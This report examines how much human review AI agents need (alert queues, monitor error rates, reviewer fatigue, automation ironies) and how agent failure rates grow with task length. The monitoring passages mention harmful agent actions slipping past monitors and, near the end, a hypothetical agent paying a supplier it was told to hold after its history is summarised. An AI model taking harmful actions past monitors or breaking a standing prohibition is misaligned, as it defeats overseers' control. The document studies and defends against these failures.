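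Backlogs form because work arrives unevenly. A reviewer can't save idle time for later, so each burst of work leaves a backlog that only spare capacity can clear. A reviewer at 95% of capacity has little to spare, and on average 19 pieces of work are waiting or under review. Above 100%, the backlog never clears, and at 110% it grows by about ten pieces every eight-hour day.

These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty can take weeks to reach the higher averages. Agents that finish at the same time cause delays much sooner. If 40 payments arrive at once, the reviewer decides the last one after three hours and 20 minutes, even with no other work that day.

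### Rare harm and false alarms

To reduce their workload, people can review only the actions that an automatic monitor flags as suspicious, but most of these may be harmless. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten (0.1%) are harmful, and the monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would raise an average of 9.5 true alerts and 99.9 false ones a day, so fewer than one alert in eleven would be real. At five minutes each, the roughly 110 alerts would take about nine hours to review.

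This is far less than the more than 800 hours needed to review all 10,000 actions. It is still too much for one person working eight hours a day, so the backlog would grow until the company added a second reviewer. Most of what the reviewers saw would be false alarms, and the monitor would still miss one harmful action every two days.

Catching more harmful actions would hardly change the workload, because nearly all alerts are false alarms. A monitor that caught 99% of harmful actions would still raise about 110 alerts. If it instead wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, it would raise about 20, half of them real, and reviewing them would take just over an hour and a half. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) therefore advises that before teams decide how to use a monitor, they use its error rates to calculate how many cases people should expect to review.

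### Whether an agent saves work

An agent saves work only if the time it frees exceeds the time that people spend on checking it and on its mistakes. Let h be the time a person would need for the task and c the time spent on instructing and checking the agent. The agent errs with probability p, and the check catches a fraction d of the errors. Fixing a caught error takes time f, and a missed one costs m, measured in the same units. If the running cost is negligible, the agent saves work when:

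h > c + pdf + p(1 − d)m

Suppose a clerk needs ten minutes to do an invoice and three to check one done by an agent. The agent gets 4% of invoices wrong, the check catches 90% of those, and the clerk redoes the caught ones from scratch. Checking and fixing then take 3.36 minutes per invoice on average, and 0.4% of invoices go out wrong. The agent saves staff time as long as each missed error creates less than about 28 hours of extra work. If each missed error creates less than about an hour and a half of extra work, skipping the check saves even more time.

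This comparison assumes that the clerk never makes a mistake. If the clerk working alone got 1% of invoices wrong, the agent with a check would be better at any value of m, because fewer errors would remain after the check. A company that wants to know whether an agent is worth using therefore has to measure its staff's error rate as well as the agent's.

The result is also sensitive to how many errors the clerk catches. If a tired clerk catches 50% of the agent's errors instead of 90%, the break-even loss per missed error drops from 28 hours to less than six.

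### A reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled an approval gate whose reviewer tires. A language model scored 125 actions by coding agents for risk, and the gate sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached a fixed number of reviews. Each review after that lowered its chance of catching one by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

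Sending every action to this reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending only some. With a capacity of 25 reviews, full review let 57% of the dangerous actions through, while the best policy sent 64% of all actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. With a capacity of 50, full review let 39% through, while the best policy sent 72% of actions and let 22% of the dangerous ones through. When fewer actions were sent, the gate approved some dangerous ones, but the reviewer was fresher for those that were sent.

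Turan's study uses a model rather than human subjects, and Turan states that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. Real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and they can take breaks or share the work. The best review percentages have little relevance to an ordinary office, because Turan had labelled about two thirds of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. If only one action in a thousand were harmful, the best share to review would probably be far smaller. Still, the study shows that a company needs to know how its reviewers perform late in the day to judge an approval rule.

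### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper problem with this kind of work. She considered industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over when something went wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means monitoring the system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

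Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. To step in when the automation fails, operators need practice, which they no longer get, and a sense of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour early to develop that sense. An emergency leaves no time for this, and it tends to need unusual actions and more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the day relied on staff who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

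If the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator also has no good basis for judging whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

Several recent works extend the argument to AI. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies that link sustained use of AI to fading skills, less critical thinking and poorer detection of mistakes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, which concluded that people mostly can't perform the required oversight. Jarmak is more cautious and regards the extension to software agents as an analogy that still lacks measurements.

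An accounts office is also easier to supervise than a chemical plant. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive, as it is when a payment is held overnight. Three other measures reduce human review, though each has a weakness.

Automated checks can handle any case covered by an exact rule, such as a repeated invoice number or a payment above a limit. Jarmak suggests using rules for these cases, language models for those that need context, and people for the final decision. But someone has to notice when a check stops working, and a model that checks another model may make the same mistakes.

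Risk-based review concentrates people's attention where harm is likely. Suppose that five of the ten harmful actions in the earlier example are among 500 payments to new bank accounts. A reviewer who checks only the alerts from that group gets about ten a day, half of them real, and spends 50 minutes on them instead of nine hours. However, the reviewer never sees the other five harmful actions. Jarmak cites a 2025 experiment in which targeted review detected about 15% more misbehaviour than blanket review at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The experiment used an artificial test of hidden misbehaviour, so the gain in ordinary work may be different.

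Sampling works well for common errors but badly for rare ones. If 4% of invoices are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain about four bad ones, enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. In the monitoring example, where missed harmful actions are rare, a reviewer who checked 100 unflagged actions every day would spend more than eight hours on them and find a missed harmful action about once in 200 days. Jarmak therefore recommends drawing extra samples from the kinds of case where the monitor is most likely to fail, then reweighting the results to match the normal mix of work.

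None of these measures keeps people in practice. If the measures work well, people handle fewer routine cases and lose skill faster, which is why Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Similarly, the accounts office could have its clerk match some invoices without the agent each week and count those hours as part of the cost of checking.

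## What benchmark data show about failure rates on longer tasks

Whether an agent saves work depends on how often it fails, and agents fail more often on longer tasks. The best-known measurements of this come from METR, the research group that tracks time horizons. Several analysts have used METR's data to work out why agents fail on long tasks, and have had to retract some of their first conclusions.

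### From task times to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the 50% time horizon to express an agent's ability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled contractors, who average about five years of relevant experience, to attempt each task with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. The agent attempts each task six times. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the result.

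METR fits a curve to the agent's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, S(t) is the agent's chance of success, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When β is 1, the agent completes half of the tasks of length h, two thirds of those half as long and one third of those twice as long. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the agent has an 80% chance of success, which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

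METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. For GPT-5, released that August, the horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts. An office that needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time should therefore plan around tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

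The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works on it. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon means the agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

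### The horizon in November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the 50% horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour and METR put the doubling time at seven months.

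METR needed new tasks because the best models had nearly exhausted the old ones. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January, used 228 tasks, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours based on these 228 tasks were unreliable.

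The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. The choice of tasks affects the trend more than these errors do. When METR revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

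Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take a human rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

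Models do worse on tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a reliable way to express that progress in hours.

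Ordinary work seems to lie somewhere in between. OpenAI's reported 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on the work its researchers delegated. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that extrapolations from METR's chart give 80% horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples are unreliable because Naam had to convert scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons. It is believable that the companies' internal horizons are shorter, though, because METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of a program checking part of it.

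### A half-life for agents

If an agent can complete a day's work, it is not obvious why it can't do two days' work by doing one day after the other. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple answer. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, never changes. Minutes here are minutes of human working time. Success then falls as radioactive atoms decay:

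S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50, the 50% horizon, acts as a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the p^n rule for a chain of steps, applied to minutes instead. Ord judged that this model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number for each agent instead of two.

Under the model, the horizon for any other success rate p is T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to METR's 15. For GPT-5, it predicts 44 minutes, well above METR's 25.

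For a 27-hour horizon, the model gives an 80% horizon of about 8.7 hours and a 99% horizon of just over 23 minutes. Both figures are illustrations, since METR didn't measure either this way. Ord also estimated that, if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the pace of November 2026, the gap would be about 22 months.

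Ord noticed that human results did not fit the constant-hazard model. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. The model predicts that they would succeed less than 1% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord's paper gives the prediction for twelve hours as 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the group mixed people of different ability.

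### The correction

Gus Hamilton, whose analysis Ord took up, refitted the data in January 2026 with a Weibull curve. Engineers use this curve for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It adds a shape parameter, k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every model, k was below 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives Hamilton's estimates as between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. On the face of it, agents that survive the start of a task become less likely to fail as they continue, and the drop is steeper for people.

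Ord accepted this in February, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate". If the rate falls as a task goes on, success would be higher than the half-life model predicts on tasks beyond the 50% horizon and lower on shorter ones. It would therefore be harder than the model suggests to get an agent to complete a short task nearly every time.

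The table applies several curves to the same 27-hour horizon.

| Curve through a 27-hour horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 0.4% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 9% |
| METR's curve, β = 0.8 | 4.8 hours | 5 minutes | 14% |

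The 80% horizons differ by a factor of about two and the 99% horizons by a factor of 17. The data don't show which is right. In Hamilton's comparison, METR's curve fitted only slightly better than the Weibull, even though the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord was inclined to think the Weibull more plausible before considering the data, and called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

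None of these curves is very reliable near a 99% success rate. For example, a Weibull curve with k = 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, which roughly matches the human results, would give humans a 99% horizon of less than a tenth of a second.

### Length as a measure of difficulty

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a possible explanation for why models fail more often on longer tasks: longer tasks have more subtasks, and so a greater chance that one of them is very hard. This explanation doesn't require risk to build up over time. Hilton treats a task as being as difficult as its hardest subtask. Suppose n_T random numbers are drawn for the task and n_M for the model, all from the same range. The model succeeds if its highest number is greater than the task's highest. Since each number is equally likely to be the highest overall, the chance of success is n_M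 / (n_M + n_T).

If n_T is proportional to the human time, this is METR's curve with β equal to 1. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians use to rate players in contests such as chess. If it is right, every model should have a β near 1. Across 14 models from GPT-2 to o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the fitted values ranged from 0.71 to 1.13, mostly a little below 1. Hilton pointed out that errors in the human times would flatten the curve and lower β in this way. The fitted value for people was 0.56, so the account works less well for them.

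Ord replied that a more natural model would have the agent face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and have to pass them all. Hilton agreed that neither model was complete. The half-life model leaves out recovery from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out failures on subtasks easier than the hardest one.

If an agent fails through occasional slips, checking its work and retrying should help a lot. If it fails because one part of a long task is beyond it, another attempt will probably fail at the same place, and that part needs a better model or a person. GPT-5's results fit a mixture of both kinds of failure, since it always failed on about a third of tasks near its horizon and sometimes failed on another third.

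### Why one curve cannot reveal the cause

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the risk of failure appear to fall during a task even when it doesn't. METR's data compare different tasks, so such a mixture could explain Hamilton's shape parameter, which seemed to show that risk falls.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but half of tasks have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of eight. The agent completes 38% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same hazard, it would complete 15% of eight-hour tasks (0.38 squared). It actually completes 25%, because nearly all of its successes at four hours were on the easier kind of task, and it still completes half of those when they last eight hours. An analyst who fitted one curve to the results would wrongly conclude that the hazard falls during a task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

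Zhao proved the point. If the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with shape k, and tasks also differ in difficulty, then for any k equal to or greater than β, some mixture of difficulties will reproduce METR's curve exactly. If β is 0.8, the hazard within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and the success curve would look the same. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these cases. A β above 1 would rule out falling and constant hazards, under the model's assumptions.

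Readers can check a published result by comparing its two horizons. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, β is at most 1. METR's published figures for GPT-5 imply a β of about 0.8, which leaves all three possibilities open. Zhao's fit to METR's data for GPT-5 gives 1.11, which would leave a rising hazard as the only possibility. The check therefore depends on how the analyst fits the curve.

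### What a second run adds

Running each task more than once gives some of the missing information, because the runs face the same difficulty. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, because the total risk is the same. If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the matching single run is shorter than two hours. In Zhao's model, the probability that two runs of length t both succeed is S(2^(1/k) × t). When k is 2, for example, two one-hour runs match a single run of about 1.4 hours.

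This works only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Otherwise, a two-hour task isn't simply a one-hour task with another hour added. Tests that record only the final result can almost never detect a violation, because a harder opening lowers the success rate on long tasks just as riskier later steps would.

Zhao therefore tested the assumption directly. In each task, a model had to apply a list of simple calculations, each using the previous result, with every value between 0 and 9. Each 48-step task began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step task. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, attempted 100 tasks of each length eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 (72%) when the task had 48 steps.

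The assumption failed in all four of Zhao's experiments, each on a fresh set of 100 tasks. In two further experiments on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the shared steps fell by 9.5 to 14 percentage points. The fourth experiment used gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 open model from OpenAI. Because it could do 24 steps almost perfectly, Zhao compared tasks of 48 and 96 steps. Its accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer task. Some of that loss came from runs that gave no readable answer, but counting all of those runs as correct on the shared steps would still leave a loss of at least 22.8 points.

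With Qwen3-8B, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens (the units of text a model reads). Asking for more steps without lengthening the lists made little difference. With gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the loss, and asking for more steps also clearly hurt. Zhao could not tell whether the models struggled to find the right entry in a longer list or lost track during the longer reasoning that followed.

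A separate check avoided the prefix assumption by comparing two points within the same long run. If the average hazard did not rise, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's result was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. Risk therefore grew faster in the second half, at least on some tasks.

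These were arithmetic puzzles given to small models without tools, so the results show that the prefix assumption can fail, not that it fails in METR's tasks. A benchmark could measure whether longer agent tasks also begin with longer or more demanding inputs. Zhao suggests recording whether each run is still correct at fixed checkpoints, and building short tasks that match the openings of long ones.

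### METR's data run by run

Zhao also applied the two-run method to METR's public records of tens of thousands of runs. The analysis relies on four assumptions that the data do not confirm. It assumes that separate runs of a task are independent once the task's difficulty is taken into account, and that the spread of difficulty is the same for long and short tasks. It also assumes that METR's curve has the right form, and that neither reruns nor exclusions depended on the results in a way that would distort the comparison.

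No version of the main analysis gave clear evidence, for any model, that the hazard falls as a task goes on. For leading models, defined as those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, several versions suggested that it rises. Runs that METR launched together might share a technical fault, which would make the hazard seem to rise when it did not, so Zhao compared runs from different batches. In METR's older set of 170 tasks, all five leading models showed a rising hazard. In the newer set of 228 tasks, three of the five leading models that allowed the comparison did.

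The result is weaker for tasks with more reliable human times. Nine of ten leading models in the newer set showed a rising hazard when Zhao used every pair of runs, but none clearly did when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed with people. If the prefix assumption fails in METR's tasks as it did in the arithmetic puzzles, an apparent rise in hazard could mean only that difficulty grows faster than human working time.

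The evidence therefore no longer supports a falling hazard, and it supports a rising one only under an assumption that has already failed once. The constant-hazard model is still useful for rough calculations near the 50% horizon, where all the curves nearly coincide, but it explains little about why agents fail.

### When a task needs 99% reliability

METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In a set of 228 tasks, three unsolvable ones would cap the success rate at 98.7%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if it does, a company cannot work out from the growth rate alone which tasks it can hand over today.

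Even the 80% horizon depends on the statistical treatment. Zhao cites an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten when tasks of equal length were allowed to differ in difficulty. A company therefore can't reliably estimate the horizon for a higher success rate by dividing a published 50% horizon by 70 or any other fixed number.

An organisation can test an agent on its own work. To show with 95% confidence that the agent succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs at least 299 runs without a failure, because an agent that succeeds exactly 99% of the time would complete that many in a row only about 5% of the time. The runs should cover many different tasks, because 300 successes on one easy invoice would not show how often the agent succeeds on others.

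The tester should also run whole tasks. In Zhao's first experiment, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 87% of 24-step tasks, and squaring that figure predicts 76% for 48 steps. Zhao's published results imply that it got all 48 steps right in at most about 22% of runs, so testing the two halves separately would have missed most of the failures.

Splitting a long task can still help if something verifies the result of each part before the next begins. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of the short tasks. An accounts office closing its books could similarly have someone confirm the invoice totals before a fresh run starts on the cash forecast. This works only where a correct intermediate result exists and someone can check it.

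An agent that succeeds half the time on average may be very dependable on some kinds of task, so a company could also reach 99% by delegating only those. Identifying them takes more runs than benchmarks usually provide. An agent with a 90% success rate on a task has a better than even chance of completing it in all six of METR's runs, so a perfect score is weak evidence of 99% reliability.

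## Experiments on single agents over many steps

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in more than length, so its data cannot isolate the effect of extra steps. Zhao's arithmetic puzzles isolated that effect on a small scale. Other researchers have run larger experiments that keep the work at each step much the same and change only the number of steps. Most used models that were small or are now old.

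### How one mistake leads to another

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested models on a simple addition task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so it measures only how reliably the model carries out instructions.

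Of seven small open models that answered without writing out any reasoning, all but the two smallest were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, that would not have happened until turn 69, but the model's accuracy per turn fell as the run continued.

Either the growing length of the history or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. When the whole history was correct, the largest open models they tested, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, still had nearly perfect accuracy. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the accuracy lost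 to a long history, but not the accuracy lost to mistakes in it.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The researchers counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the effect is not just old errors carried forward.

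With reasoning switched on, however, the Qwen3 models wrote out their working before answering, and they were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one of only correct answers. This may be because reasoning models' training rewards correct answers instead of likely continuations, or because the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn from scratch. The experiment did not separate these explanations.

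Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one reply. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 about one per 1,900.

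Those two error rates would look almost identical on a short test, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points to a one-step score, but it increases the length of task a model can complete with 50% probability from 69 steps to 693.

Other remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier totals, the Gemma models improved at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner. The reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Taking a majority vote at each turn barely helped.

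### Ten models on tasks of minutes and hours

On more realistic tasks, success falls less steadily as tasks get longer. For *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long they would take a person. Ten openly available models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8% on tasks of five to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours and 52.1% on longer tasks.

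Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster as tasks get longer than they would if errors were independent. They treat tasks in the second group as twice as long as those in the first, and tasks in the third as four times as long. If errors were independent, the success rate would be the first group's rate squared in the second group and raised to the fourth power in the third. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of tasks in the first group, so it should have completed 33% in the third, but it completed 22%. Mistral Nemo should have completed 29% in the second group but completed 12%.

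These two examples are not typical. Under the same rule, six of the ten models fall below the prediction in the second group, one of them by a fraction of a point, but only two do in the third, where Mistral Nemo is above it. The multipliers also favour the claim, since an hour-long task is far more than four times as long as a five-minute one. The data show that success falls with length, but not that it generally falls faster than p^n.

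The time a task would take a person is also a poor measure of how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that would take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 with partial credit, fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. This is consistent with the idea that the number of steps matters more than human time, although the two kinds of work also differ in other ways.

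Some of the long tasks may have failed because of the harness, which allowed each run 120,000 input tokens and stopped any agent that made the same call three times within six steps. Despite these limits, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each completed about 80% of the longest tasks.

### Sixteen steps along a hidden chain

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) varied the number of steps from two to 32. Nine models, mostly small or from 2024, produced 10,664 runs on four artificial tasks. In three of the tasks, the agent receives a series of instructions to update several account balances, track a variable as its value changes, or edit a short string. In the fourth, the agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and must inspect each one to find the next, so it can't plan the route in advance.

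The geometric curve, p^n, fitted best of three candidates in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, though the best of three curves can still fit badly. If p^n held on the hidden chain, the success rate at 16 steps would be the square of the rate at eight. The table compares this prediction with the results for the seven models that always succeeded at two steps.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 16 steps, predicted from 8 |
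|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 7% | 13% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

The percentages look like fractions of 15 runs, so small differences mean little. Qwen2.5-7B did better at 16 steps than at four, which no theory of accumulating errors predicts. But Qwen2.5-72B's drop from 87% to 13% is too large to be chance, and it is much steeper than p^n implies. This model scored 100% up to four steps, so a test that stopped there would have missed the drop.

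Mittal argues that the hazard rises during a run, citing a fall in average step accuracy from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. But a hazard rate counts only runs that have not yet failed. Agents in these tasks rarely recovered, so a balance that went wrong at step five would usually still be wrong at step 25. Some of the decline probably comes from counting the same early mistakes again. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each addition separately.

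The forecasts in the paper contain a plainer error. Mittal projects 42% success on tasks of eight steps and 24% on tasks of 100, and says that both figures come from a mean step reliability of 0.61 and the geometric law. But that law gives about 2% for eight steps (0.61^8) and practically zero for 100 (0.61^100). Averaging the models' success rates instead of their step reliabilities could produce figures of this size, because a few nearly perfect results would raise the average. Whatever the cause, the projections are unsuitable for planning.

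The best agents of late 2026 also do not collapse within 16 steps. Models that complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks must routinely get through far more dependent steps than that. Some of the trouble in Mittal's runs also came from output that the harness could not read as a valid action. This happened at least once in 21% of the runs, and a better harness might catch and retry many of these outputs.

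### What happens when the history is shortened

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether an agent does better when the harness shortens its history. Sinha and colleagues found that models lasted longer when they saw only the most recent turns, and longer still as that window shrank. Mittal found the opposite. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third when the agent had its full history, and by half when the history was shortened.

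The difference probably comes from what the model has to remember in each task. In the adding task, the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so deleting them removes only old mistakes. An agent that keeps several account balances may need a figure from twenty turns ago. Shortening the history is therefore safe when the harness keeps what later steps will need, which is much easier for a running total than for a set of company accounts.

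Mittal concludes more broadly that the number of steps, rather than the length of the context, causes failure. The comparison does not quite support this, because the shortened version removed information as well as text. In a more informative comparison, Mittal put all the instructions in a single prompt. Success started lower but declined at about the same rate, so the back-and-forth of a conversation probably did not cause the decline.

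Khanal and colleagues' second harness let agents save notes, which it then added to every later prompt. On tasks of more than half an hour, this helped none of the ten models and hurt six. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes used up steps and rereading them used up the limited input tokens, so notes might help an agent that has more of both.

A summary can also drop an instruction, which may be more dangerous than losing a fact, because the agent can still find a missing invoice number in the ledger but has no reason to look for a forgotten prohibition. Chen and colleagues warn that a harness takes some risk with correctness when it summarises or discards intermediate state. Suppose the manager of the accounts office tells the agent, halfway through the batch, not to pay one supplier until a dispute is settled. If the harness then condenses its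 history to "files 1 to 20 processed", the agent may pay that supplier's next invoice because it matches the order.

This is a plausible failure, but the experiments by Sinha, Mittal and Khanal and their colleagues do not show how common it is, because they all scored the result of the task, not whether the agent obeyed an earlier rule. A direct test would give agents a rule at the start, vary how often the harness summarises, and count violations. Even without such a test, an office can have the harness keep standing rules outside the text it summarises, or enforce them by blocking the payment.

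### A million moves without an error

If a long history causes errors, a developer can give the model almost no history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this with the Towers of Hanoi in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

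For every move, a program made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025 that does not use extended reasoning. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a simple strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. The model replied with its move and the resulting position.

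The program collected at least three replies for each move and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It then put the resulting position into the prompt for the next move. It also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or wrongly formatted, because such replies tended to follow errors in the model's reasoning. About one in 1,000 shorter replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies of more than about 700 tokens. Discarding bad replies helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

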